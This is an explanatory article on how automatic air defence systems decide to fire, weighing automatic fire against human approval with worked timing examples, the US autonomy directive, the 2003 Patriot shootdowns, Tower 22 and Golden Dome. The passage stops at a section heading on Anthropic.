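# Automatic air defence and the risk of shooting down friendly or civilian aircraft

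## How an air defence system decides to fire

An air defence system detects aircraft and missiles and destroys them before they reach what it protects, such as a ship, an air base or a city. Its main parts are radars, a command post where a crew works with computers, launchers, and the interceptors (missiles or shells) that the launchers fire. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that at least 89 states operate such systems. Many modern systems can go from first radar contact to launch with very little human action.

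The defender's own fighters, allied aircraft and airliners share the sky, and air defences have shot down all three. Soldiers call it fratricide when the aircraft is their own or an ally's. Some specialists would let the system fire by itself, because a fast missile leaves no time for a person to think. Others want a person to decide every shot. A third group distrusts half-automatic systems, in which the machine recommends and a crew approves. To choose between these views, readers need to know which parts of the decision the software makes and which the crew makes.

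Computers took over this work in stages. According to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), anti-aircraft gunners needed little coordination because they filled the air with shells and fired at whatever threatened them. Long-range bombers changed that in the 1950s. Guided missiles were too expensive to fire in such numbers, so the aim became to have the best-placed unit fire one missile, or at most two, at each attacker. Fighters also attacked these bombers, so someone had to keep the missile batteries from hitting the fighters. By the 1970s the US Army had a command computer, Missile Minder, that recommended which unit should take which target and could generate the orders automatically. Patriot, the American missile system that entered service in the early 1980s, built some of that logic into the weapon itself.

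After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles in 1967, American engineers developed Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that fires at such missiles in the last seconds before they would hit a ship. Bode and Watts catalogue 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have used, and sort them into close-in weapons like Phalanx, area defence systems with a longer reach, and ballistic missile defence systems. Some systems fit more than one category, and most belong to a wider network that also sends them data from distant radars.

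### From radar echo to launch

In a hypothetical case, a fighter is flying home to an air base guarded by a missile battery. An electrical fault has disabled its transponder, the radio that should reply to identification signals from friendly radars, and the pilot has not noticed. The fighter is flying at 250 metres per second when the battery's radar first detects it, 100 km away.

The first step is to detect objects by radar. Software discards echoes that resemble ground, weather or birds and passes on the rest, so the operator sees symbols on a screen instead of the raw echoes. The crew can concentrate the search on one sector, change the radar's sensitivity or switch it off. Crews sometimes switch it off because anti-radiation missiles home in on radar emissions and threaten the battery.

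Next the software links successive echoes into a track, a running record of one object's position, height, speed and heading. It has to match new echoes to existing tracks, and it can make mistakes when two aircraft fly close together or cross paths. Two tracks may merge, or a label may pass from one aircraft to the other. The crew can read the figures for any track, and drop or relabel it, but the screen may not show that a label has switched aircraft.

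The software then classifies the track by comparing its speed, height and path with stored profiles of different kinds of object. A ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast, while an anti-radiation missile flies in a straight line towards the radar. The profiles partly overlap, so a fighter diving towards the battery can match a missile's profile for some seconds. The crew sees the resulting label and, on most systems, can overrule it if they have time and a reason to doubt it.

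Identification is the separate step of deciding whether an object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. People often confuse it with classification, which hides one way things go wrong. If the software wrongly classifies a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile, the aircraft's lack of a transponder signal looks normal rather than like a fault to investigate, because nobody expects a missile to carry a transponder.

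The software ranks the tracks on the screen, mainly by how soon each could reach something the battery protects. Bode and Watts describe this ranking as the product of parameters that people programmed beforehand. A crew can usually move a track up or down the list. For each target near the top, the software then works out where an interceptor could meet it and proposes a launcher and a number of missiles. The crew can pick another launcher or hold missiles back for a later attack.

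How the system fires depends on its operating mode, discussed below. After launch, the radar tracks both the interceptor and the target, and software estimates whether the target has been destroyed. The crew sees this estimate and can fire again. On some systems, the crew also has a few seconds to correct a mistaken launch by destroying the interceptor in flight.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much time the crew has to decide. Suppose the interceptor flies at 1,000 metres per second and the crew wants to stop any attacker at least 20 km from the base. The interceptor takes 20 seconds to fly that far, and the fighter covers 5 km in that time, so the last useful launch comes when the fighter is 25 km away, five minutes after detection. If the radar instead detects a ballistic missile at the same range, approaching at 1,500 metres per second, the crew has 33 seconds to launch. Real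 numbers vary a great deal, but the difference between minutes and seconds is why one battery may need two ways of firing.

### Telling friend from foe

The main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer it. In the encrypted military version, the correct answer depends on a secret key that the battery and aircraft share and that changes on a schedule. An enemy without the key cannot compute the answer, so a valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

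IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile. The transponder may have failed, as in our case. Ground staff may have loaded the previous day's key, or the pilot may have switched the transponder off over enemy territory and forgotten to switch it back on. A turning aircraft can block its own antenna with a wing. The fault may also be in the battery's own equipment, in which case the battery receives no replies from any friendly aircraft. Airliners never reply to the encrypted signal because they do not carry the key.

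Civil transponders work on the same principle without the secrecy. Air traffic control assigns each flight a four-digit code, and the transponder returns the code and the aircraft's height. Many aircraft also broadcast their position, which they mostly get from satellite navigation. These signals help a crew recognise an airliner, but anybody can transmit a civil code, and jamming of satellite signals can make the broadcast position wrong by many kilometres. Military pilots often turn the civil transponder off in wartime to avoid revealing where they are.

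A second source is the data link, an encrypted radio network over which friendly aircraft report their position and identity every few seconds. Software at the battery matches each report to a radar track. The battery receives no report if the aircraft has no terminal, hills block the signal, or the battery has dropped off the network. Even when reports arrive, a small error in the battery's record of its own location or bearing can put them out of line with the correct radar tracks. The software may then label the wrong aircraft as friendly and leave the right one unlabelled.

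Planners also set aside corridors and heights for friendly and civilian aircraft, which need no extra equipment to use them, and crews treat a track inside one as probably harmless. According to Bode and Watts, the system checks each track against approved engagement zones, which it builds from civilian and friendly flight paths that people have supplied. The check therefore depends on those flight paths being up to date. It can fail if a damaged fighter leaves its corridor to take a shorter route home, if a battery is using the previous day's corridors, or if an enemy who has noticed where friendly aircraft fly takes the same route.

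Flight behaviour is evidence too. An aircraft that climbs steadily along an airway is probably an airliner, and one that flies low and fast towards an air base is probably either attacking it or returning to it. A returning fighter can look like an attacker because it is fast, descending and heading straight for the base the battery protects.

The crew, or a controller on its behalf, can also radio a warning to an unknown aircraft and ask it to identify itself, using the distress frequencies that military and civil aviation share. The caller does not know the callsign and has to describe the aircraft by its position, height and speed, so a pilot who hears the warning may not realise who it is meant for. Other pilots never hear it because they are listening to a different frequency. Each attempt takes perhaps half a minute of the five minutes the crew has.

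These methods are not independent, so it is wrong to assume that they are very unlikely to all fail together. Damaged aircraft, which most need to be recognised, are often the least able to identify themselves. One electrical fault can disable the transponder, data link and radio at once, and the damage that caused it may also have forced the pilot out of the corridor.

### Orders that restrict or free fire

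After this process, the returning fighter is correctly classified as unknown. Commanders have already given orders for what happens to unknown aircraft before the track appears.

Rules of engagement state when a crew may fire and at what. They may require either a hostile act or clear signs that one is coming, or they may let the crew infer hostility from an aircraft's position, speed and failure to respond. Governments publish few of these rules. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) leaves out the American rules because the US military classifies them.

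Within the rules, a commander can tighten or loosen the limits on a battery's fire from hour to hour. Western forces use three standard orders. Under "weapons hold" a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at tracks it has positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at any track it has not positively identified as friendly. Tight and free differ only in how they treat unidentified tracks, so a crew may fire at the fighter with the dead transponder under weapons free but not under weapons tight, even with the same radar picture and software. Headquarters can also require the battery to ask permission before each launch, which gives the battery the benefit of headquarters' wider picture as long as the radio link holds.

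### The same fighter in two modes

In semi-automatic mode the system recommends a target and fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode it fires at targets that meet preset criteria unless an operator stops it. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. Semi-automatic fire matches the fifth step, in which the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. Automatic fire matches the sixth, in which the person has a limited time to veto it. The steps are adjacent, but they have opposite results when an operator hesitates or is looking at another screen. The system then holds fire in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode it fires at any target that meets the criteria.

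In semi-automatic mode, the software correctly classifies the fighter as an aircraft, but gets no IFF reply and marks it unknown. The fighter rises in the ranking as it approaches the base, and the system proposes an engagement. The operator has a few minutes in which he can send the IFF question again, call on the distress frequency, and ask the base whether it is missing anyone. Asking the base is probably the most useful step, and no sensor does it. If the order is weapons tight, he should not fire. If it is weapons free, he may, and the fighter's survival then depends on whether he makes these checks first.

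An operator who has to approve the strikes a system recommends may do so by reflex. The US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons said that such an operator exercises little or no judgment over the use of force, in a statement quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh. Bode and Watts argue that when a system runs at machine speed, the power to approve becomes in practice a brief chance to veto. This is plausible for a missile that leaves the operator 33 seconds. It is less plausible for an aircraft that leaves five minutes, unless the display leads the operator to believe he has only 33 seconds, as it may when the software has mislabelled the track.

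In automatic mode, the preset criteria determine whether the battery fires at the same approaching fighter. If the crew has enabled automatic fire against ballistic missiles only and the software labels the fighter an aircraft, the criteria do not match and the system does not fire. The fighter is safer here than it was with a hasty operator in semi-automatic mode. But if the fighter dives and its track fits a missile profile for a few seconds, the criteria match and the launch sequence starts. The lack of a transponder reply does not cast doubt on the missile label, because missiles have no transponders. The operator can still stop the launch, but only if within those seconds he notices one track among several and has grounds to think the label wrong. Misclassification of this kind played a part in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. If the crew has extended automatic fire to any track that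 is inside a given zone and lacks a friendly identification, the system can shoot the fighter down without any software error, while working as its designers intended.

Knowing that a system is automatic is not enough to judge the danger to a friendly aircraft. The danger also depends on which classes of object the firing criteria cover and how the system treats unknown objects. Official statements often omit these details. Lord Astor, answering for the British Ministry of Defence in 2014, told Parliament that a human has to authorise weapons release even on defensive systems such as Phalanx. Yet the ministry's doctrine, which Bode and Watts also cite, describes an automatic mode in which Phalanx can destroy incoming rockets within very limited parameters. These statements are easiest to reconcile if switching on the automatic mode counts as authorisation. A person would then have authorised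 firing in general, perhaps hours earlier, without having looked at the particular track.

### One switch, two legal categories

There is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes the American definition as the most commonly cited. It comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs how the American armed forces develop and use such weapons.

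The directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track, identify and rank targets by itself, and even decide when to fire, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

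How the directive classifies a weapon depends largely on what it means to "select" a target. An operator can select a specific group, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a general class of targets, or even a particular model of aircraft, does not count as a specific group. An operator who switches on automatic fire against ballistic missiles has chosen a class. The software then selects each missile, which makes the battery an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. When the operator switches back to semi-automatic mode, the battery functions as a semi-autonomous weapon, with the same radar, code and crew. Hawley and colleagues describe switching Patriot to automatic mode as "trading control" to the computer rather than sharing it.

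Sources differ on how to classify a system that picks the target and waits for approval. The American definition calls it semi-autonomous because the operator keeps the final choice. Bode and Watts mainly distinguish operators "in the loop", who make the choices, from those "on the loop", who supervise and react to the machine's choices, and they put this operator on the loop. The disagreement is over whether approving a machine's suggestion counts as selecting the target. The US directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* does not settle this by requiring a person in the loop for every shot. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this widely cited rule does not exist.

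The switch matters less in official review, because the Department of Defense counts a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous, whichever mode its crew normally uses. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must ordinarily approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. But the department exempts from this approval operator-supervised systems that select and engage equipment, such as incoming missiles, in the local defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles against time-critical or massed attacks. A battery that guards an air base against missiles fits that description. The exemption depends on how planners intend to use the system, not on how often friendly aircraft cross its field of fire. The department separately requires realistic testing and an interface that makes clear to operators which actions are theirs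 and which the system will take.

These categories may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still treated the update as pending, and criticised the routine use of "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous" as synonyms.

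## The case for letting the system fire by itself

Supporters of automatic fire argue mainly that humans may have too little time to respond. Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, says that machines must run the defence of the United States against hypersonic missiles and massed attacks without waiting for human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave two examples in a March 2026 podcast, during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may be unable to make out the target. In the other, a laser shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. Michael asked who could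 oppose using the laser this way, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

The argument behind these examples has four premises. Some attacks leave a person too little time to decide. A large attack can present more targets than a crew can handle, even if they would have had time to deal with any one of them. Holding fire is also dangerous, because a missile that gets through kills people. Finally, the people who approve shots make mistakes too. People, not software, decided to fire at American fighters over the Red Sea in 2024 and over Kuwait in 2026. If all four premises hold, requiring a person to approve every shot leads to more deaths during an attack and protects friendly aircraft less than it seems to.

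The last premise shows that people are an unreliable check, but software could be worse. Comparing the two would require error rates for both in the same airspace.

### How many seconds the crew has

Missiles that fly just above the sea leave a ship very little time to react, because the curve of the earth hides them from its radar until they are close. A radar can first detect an object at a range of roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the object in metres. The factor of 4.12 allows for the atmosphere bending radar waves slightly downwards. For a radar 20 m above the sea and a missile flying at 5 m, the range is about 27.6 km.

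Assume that the ship wants to hit the missile 10 km away, and that its interceptor averages 900 metres per second. The time left for a decision is then

t = (D − K)/v − K/u

where D is the range of detection, K the range of interception, v the speed of the missile and u the speed of the interceptor. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, takes 59 seconds to get from the horizon to the 10 km mark. The interceptor needs 11 seconds to reach the same point, so the ship has about 48 seconds to decide. If the missile flies at 900 metres per second, the ship has about 8.

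The crew does not get all of this time, because the radar has to detect the missile several times before the software can reliably calculate its speed and heading. If that takes five seconds, the operator has 43 seconds left in one case and about 3 in the other. In 43 seconds he can repeat the IFF query and perhaps make one radio call. In 3 seconds he can only accept or ignore what the software proposes, so requiring his approval adds delay but hardly any checking.

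These figures also allow for only one shot. If the crew wants five seconds to check whether the first interceptor hit, and still be able to fire a second, the 48 seconds shrink to about 26. This is impossible against the faster missile, because the first interceptor would have to launch while the missile was still 49 km away, far beyond the horizon.

How much time a ship has to respond depends on its side's equipment as well as on the missile. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m could in principle detect the same missile from about 235 km, which gives the ship around four minutes even if the missile flies at 900 metres per second. Keeping such an aircraft overhead day and night is expensive, and its radar has to pick out a small missile among echoes from the waves. But a navy that keeps one there has a much weaker case for automatic fire than a navy that relies on a radar on a mast.

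Friendly and civilian aircraft usually leave more time because they fly higher and no faster than the slower missile. The table applies the same formula to them, with the same ship and interceptor. The detection ranges for the two highest aircraft are assumptions, because the horizon is so distant at those heights that detection is limited by the radar's power instead.

| Object | Height | Speed | Detection range | Time to decide |
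|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sea-skimming missile | 5 m | 900 m/s | 27.6 km | 8 seconds |
| Slower sea-skimming missile | 5 m | 300 m/s | 27.6 km | 48 seconds |
| Fighter returning low | 100 m | 250 m/s | 60 km | 3 minutes |
| Fighter returning at medium height | 3,000 m | 250 m/s | 100 km (assumed) | nearly 6 minutes |
| Airliner | 10,000 m | 250 m/s | 200 km (assumed) | over 12 minutes |

Air defenders around Washington work with margins at the short end of this range. A subsonic jet crosses 30 miles in less than four minutes and a single-engine light plane in less than fifteen, according to The War Zone's *Here Is What Really Happened With That Mysterious Washington D.C. Air Defense Scare*. Defenders have no time at all if a drone first appears deep inside the airspace, according to the same article. The same would be true of a fighter that comes out from behind a hill close to a battery.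 Apart from such cases, the lack of time is a very strong argument for firing automatically at fast missiles but a weak one for firing automatically at aircraft.

### Attacks too large for a crew

A saturation attack sends so many weapons at once that the defenders run out of time, attention or interceptors. If 20 of the slower missiles cross the horizon over ten seconds, the last chance to fire at the final missile comes 58 seconds after the first one appears. An operator who needs ten seconds for each decision can make five decisions by then, so the other 15 missiles get through without anyone firing at them.

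The United States expects attacks of this kind. In April 2026, a senator asked General Michael Guetlein, who runs the planned American missile shield Golden Dome, how many missiles, drones and other attack weapons China has. Guetlein would not give the classified numbers, but said they range from several hundred to tens of thousands depending on the type, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026). Lieutenant General Heath Collins, director of the Missile Defense Agency, told the same hearing that the size and complexity of salvos remained "a very tough problem".

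Automatic fire solves only part of that problem. Software can order 20 launches almost at once, but the battery still needs 20 interceptors ready to fire and a radar that can support them all. Collins wanted better battle management as well as cheaper interceptors in larger numbers.

A crew can also approve targets as a group. If 20 tracks come in together from the sea, an operator can approve them all with one action, and the American directive would still class this as semi-autonomous. But he checks each track less carefully, and if a friendly fighter has strayed among the missiles, his approval covers it too. Group approval also suits a uniform salvo better than a mixed one. Senator Jacky Rosen pointed out at the hearing that recent attacks in Ukraine and the Middle East combined cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and drones, which differ widely in speed and height.

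### What went wrong at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan near the borders with Syria and Iraq, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The next day Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, cited two unnamed American officials who thought the defenders might have confused the drone with an American one returning to the base at the same time. The officials said this was why nobody had tried to shoot it down. If they were right, the crew mistook an enemy for a friend, which is the opposite of the error that causes fratricide.

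The following week, *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, by Horton, Nakashima and Oakford, gave a different account. The military's initial assessment was that American forces had probably not detected the drone, perhaps because it flew so low, and that the base had no system able to shoot it down.

The Army's later investigation corrected both accounts. Stars and Stripes (2025) published a description of it based on a heavily redacted report of more than 4,500 pages. At 5:30 a.m. the night crew was watching an American drone finish a surveillance flight. A minute later the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew was still following the friendly drone as it came in to land, and a powerful camera was trained on it too. Nobody assessed the unknown track or told the base to take cover. The explosion came about four minutes later.

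Crew members told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. So the crew failed to examine the attacking drone, and does not seem to have identified it as friendly. The investigators also found exhaustion, poor drills, confusion about who was in charge, and radars that could not distinguish drones from other objects. The Army afterwards cut the night shift from twelve hours to eight.

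Automatic fire would not have saved the three soldiers, because the base had no system that could shoot drones down. Four months earlier, the Army's Middle East command had turned down the base's request for one. Units getting ready in the United States to deploy needed the only one available. The base had only electronic equipment meant to disable drones or disrupt their flight. An alarm that sounded automatically for any unidentified object approaching the base might have helped, and a false alarm would only have disturbed the soldiers' sleep.

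The crew also had more time than a ship's crew facing a fast missile. *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025), a study by the American think tank FPRI, explains that drones are hard to detect early because they fly low and stay below the radar horizon until they are close. But they also fly slowly. At an assumed 50 metres per second, a drone needs four minutes to cover 12 km, which is long enough to look at a track and wake a base. Tower 22 is evidence that tired and distracted people miss things, which is a good reason to automate the watching.

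This case is a weaker reason to automate the shooting. A gun or laser set to fire at unidentified drones would have had to distinguish the attacking drone from an American one that was landing at the same time. The militants may have timed their attack for the landing, expecting the base to have a poor view of anything else. Michael's example of a laser protecting sleeping soldiers is very similar, but he does not mention the friendly drone.

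### Automatic against missiles, manual against aircraft

The usual compromise is to let the system fire by itself at missiles but require a person's approval to fire at aircraft. Patriot follows a version of this. According to the US Army's manual, as described in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, crews may engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic or manual mode, and typically use automatic. The manual allows them to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide".

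If the reason for automatic fire is that some attacks arrive too fast for people to decide, it makes sense to let the system fire by itself at targets that leave only seconds to respond and have nobody on board. People can still decide whether to fire when they have minutes and the target may carry a friendly pilot or 200 passengers.

Patriot's rule groups cruise missiles, including the sea-skimming missiles in the table, with aircraft, even though nobody is on board. This is probably because many cruise missiles fly at about the height and speed of a low-flying jet, so a system allowed to fire at cruise missiles by itself could easily fire at a jet. If so, the rule separates tracks that look like aircraft from tracks that do not.

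The compromise therefore works only if the system can tell missiles from aircraft. No friendly aircraft flies 5 metres above the sea at 900 metres per second, so in the case that leaves 8 seconds, speed and height alone are almost enough to identify the missile. A missile at 300 metres per second is harder to distinguish from a fighter, but it also leaves more time. When the missiles that leave the least time are also the easiest to identify, as they are here, automatic fire carries less risk to friendly aircraft than the general debate suggests.

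Anti-radiation missiles are a worse case, as the example of the diving fighter showed. In 2003 Patriot software misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot crews shot both down. The manual still allows automatic fire against only these two classes. A rule based on the type of target would not have protected either aircraft, because the software had put both in the wrong class.

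American policy permits automatic defence more widely than the Patriot manual does. The Department of Defense exempts local defence from senior review, even when the weapon is elsewhere and defends the base over a network. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. The third premise is much weaker there, because an attack that gets through may destroy only equipment. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses whom Brookings cites, argues that forces should accept more risk to uncrewed systems and wait for a better look before firing. A commander can order this under the present rules, but the exemption does not require it.

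### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is meant to protect the entire United States against cruise, hypersonic and ballistic missiles, as well as drones, and to have a first operational capability in the summer of 2028. Officials and others close to the programme have given quite different accounts of the human role in it.

In March 2025 General Francisco Lozano of the US Army described plans to add autonomy to the defences the Army is building on Guam, and to have the results ready for Golden Dome after 2027. The Army would begin by defining what human operators do at each terminal, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). That August a speaker quoted by Defense One (2025) wanted to move the human "from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop'" for fire control, and to cut the crew from a dozen people to two. But he also said the software would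 recommend interceptions, which sounds more like semi-automatic fire. In Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026), a defence official was more cautious that February, describing AI that would quickly present options to decision-makers.

In August 2026, Guetlein said he wants operators to be able to choose how much of the process is automatic, "from none to fully automated", and expects them to move towards full automation as a fight speeds up, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. This differs from the compromise in the Patriot manual, which ties automatic fire to the type of target. The two approaches are compatible if operators can set the level separately for missiles and aircraft. With a single setting, increasing automation during a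 heavy missile attack would also reduce human control over fire at aircraft.

Crew size also matters. Two people cannot examine as many tracks as twelve, so a force that cuts its crews because it expects automation may no longer be able to use the manual setting in a large attack, whatever its policy is.

Michael considers an automatic response to a hypersonic missile low-risk because the interception happens in space. That is a good argument for interceptors in space, where there are no airliners to hit, but it does not apply to the drones and cruise missiles that Golden Dome is also supposed to stop, which fly in the same airspace as American civilian aircraft.

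The exemption for local defence also probably does not cover the whole project. Guetlein told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Guam needs a point defence, while the homeland needs an area defence. The 2023 text, read plainly, would require senior approval for a weapon that fires automatically to defend a whole region. The rewrite the president ordered in June 2026 could change this.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of that rewrite. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire, and that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing it. An ally that lost an aircraft or civilians in this way might restrict American bases or overflight. The warning matters for the compromise by type of target, because an enemy who knows which tracks trigger automatic fire has a reason to make a friendly aircraft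 resemble one of those tracks.

A draft defence bill that a U.S. Senate committee approved in June would require human supervision of autonomous weapons and a means of stopping them, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Automatic fire with a human veto would meet that requirement, even against a missile that leaves the operator 3 seconds to use the veto. The bill, which may not pass in this form, would also set up a record of system failures and near misses. If that record included cases in which software labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile but did not fire, it would provide some of the evidence needed for the compromise.

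## The case for a human decision before each shot

The strict version of this view requires a person to approve every shot, including shots at missiles. A milder version requires approval only when the target may have people on board, which is close to the rule in the Patriot manual. Supporters of both argue that a track's identity is often uncertain, and that a person may have information the software lacks. They add that the law of war obliges an attacker to check targets, and that someone must be accountable for a wrongful shot. These reasons do not all support the same rule. For example, the legal duty to check targets protects airliners much better than it protects friendly fighters.

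### How sure a crew has to be

Let p be the crew's estimate of the probability that a track is hostile. If the track is hostile and the crew holds fire, A people die in the attack. If it is friendly or civilian and the crew shoots it down, F people die. Assuming that the interceptor always hits, firing costs fewer lives on average only if

p > F/(A + F)

Suppose an attack would kill 20 people at the base, and the track is either hostile or an airliner with 200 people on board. To minimise expected deaths, the crew should fire only if it is at least 91% sure that the track is hostile. If the track is either hostile or a friendly fighter with one pilot, the threshold drops to about 5%, so the crew should fire even when the aircraft is very probably friendly. Hardly any commander would accept that, because an air force cannot operate near batteries that its own pilots fear. The right threshold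 depends on how much weight people give to such effects, which radar cannot measure.

But a commander can choose the weights in advance, and software will apply them more consistently than a tired operator. The US government also argues that automation can improve identification. In a 2018 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it wrote that automated functions can let weapons hit military targets more accurately, with less risk to civilians.

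A threshold fixed in advance can become wrong because A and F change. If the soldiers at the base have reached their shelters, an attack might kill 2 people instead of 20, and the threshold for the possible fighter rises from 5% to 33%. Someone has to know this and tell the system. The formula also assumes that the crew must fire now or lose the chance. In the earlier example of the returning fighter, the crew could wait five minutes and still be able to fire, and in that time one answer from the air base could move p from 50% to almost zero. Software can wait too, but waiting helps only if new information reaches it.

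A fast sea-skimming missile leaves no time to check its identity, so uncertainty about identity is a reason to require human approval mainly for shots at aircraft.

### What a person can find out

Autonomous weapons cannot understand the subtle clues that reveal what people intend, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). This argument is stronger for soldiers in a street than for air defence, where a human operator cannot see the pilot either. But the operator, unlike an automatic system, can ask questions nobody planned for, and may learn that an airliner left two hours late, that the neighbouring battery has dropped off the data link, or that the base expects a damaged fighter.

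Engineers could give the software much of this information, and what people know can also mislead them. The crew at Tower 22 knew that an American drone was landing and watched that drone while another flew in. Supporters of human judgment do not deny such mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) opens his case for human judgment with a long firefight that his own Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009.

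Still, software can use only the kinds of information its designers built it to receive. A track file usually has no field for information from a phone call about a damaged fighter. A language model that processes messages and radio traffic might narrow this gap, if it were reliable enough.

By the same argument, a rule that only requires the operator to approve each shot is inadequate, because he can press the button without phoning anyone first. A more useful rule would list the checks he must make while time allows.

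### What the law of war requires

The main treaty text is the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, do everything feasible to verify that a target is one, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties. These duties apply even to a purely defensive battery, because the protocol's definition of attacks includes acts of violence in defence.

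These duties clearly cover an airliner, but they give much less protection to the returning fighter, because it is a military aircraft and the law of war does not generally protect soldiers from their own side. The fighter's protection has to come from rules of engagement and military discipline. The US directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* covers both cases in one term, "unintended engagement", which includes any use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

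The protocol requires feasible precautions but does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can take many of these precautions beforehand by limiting automatic fire to certain classes of target, hours and areas. When a missile is 3 seconds from hitting a ship, a further check may not be feasible, and holding fire does not count as a precaution if it lets the missile hit.

Precautions can go out of date, because a commander who approves the firing criteria at dawn cannot know that an airliner will divert around a storm at noon. The duty to call off a mistaken attack lasts until impact, so a person or a system has to keep checking. This supports having at least a supervisor who is able to stop a shot, and requiring human approval before each shot when there is time for a person to find out more.

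In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. It proposed limits on the types of target and the area and duration of use, along with human supervision that allows time to intervene. It also suggested confining these weapons to places without civilians. A ship that fires automatically at missiles in an empty stretch of sea could meet all of these conditions, but a battery beneath a civilian air route would have trouble meeting the condition that no civilians be present.

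Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In March 2026 Human Rights Watch urged them to strengthen a draft treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate others. About 30 countries want a complete, preemptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the United States does not, and the talks work by consensus. A ban on every weapon that selects and engages targets by itself would cover Phalanx and Patriot in their automatic modes, but a treaty that regulated such weapons could leave both in service with limits on when and where crews may switch those modes on.

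### Who answers for the shot

Suppose a battery in automatic mode shoots down the returning fighter because the fighter's track briefly matched a missile's profile. Programmers wrote the profile, a commander approved the criteria hours earlier, and an operator failed to veto the shot within a few seconds. Each can plausibly blame the others. Human Rights Watch argues that the opacity and unpredictability of autonomous weapons would make it difficult to hold individual operators or developers responsible. If a person had to approve the shot, investigators could at least start with that person's decision.

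If a human must approve each shot, investigators might blame the operator who approved a mistaken one without finding out what caused the mistake. An operator who approved a shot at a track labelled "ballistic missile" relied on a label he had no time to test, and he may deserve less blame than anyone else involved.

The commander still bears responsibility even though he did not choose the individual target. The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about software agents in business, but its definition of an agent includes autonomous weapons. It notes that in civil liability a person needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about, so an agent's unpredictability is no excuse.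 By the same reasoning, a commander who switches on automatic fire beneath an airway can foresee that the battery might hit an airliner, even if he could not have predicted the software error.

A criminal conviction usually requires something like knowledge or intent, and a commander who never saw the track would often have had neither. The accountability argument for a human decision before each shot is therefore strongest where only a criminal conviction would be enough. For compensation, discipline and repair, a reliable log of who set the criteria, when, and on what information may be more useful than a signed approval for each shot.

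### Anthropic and the incoming missile

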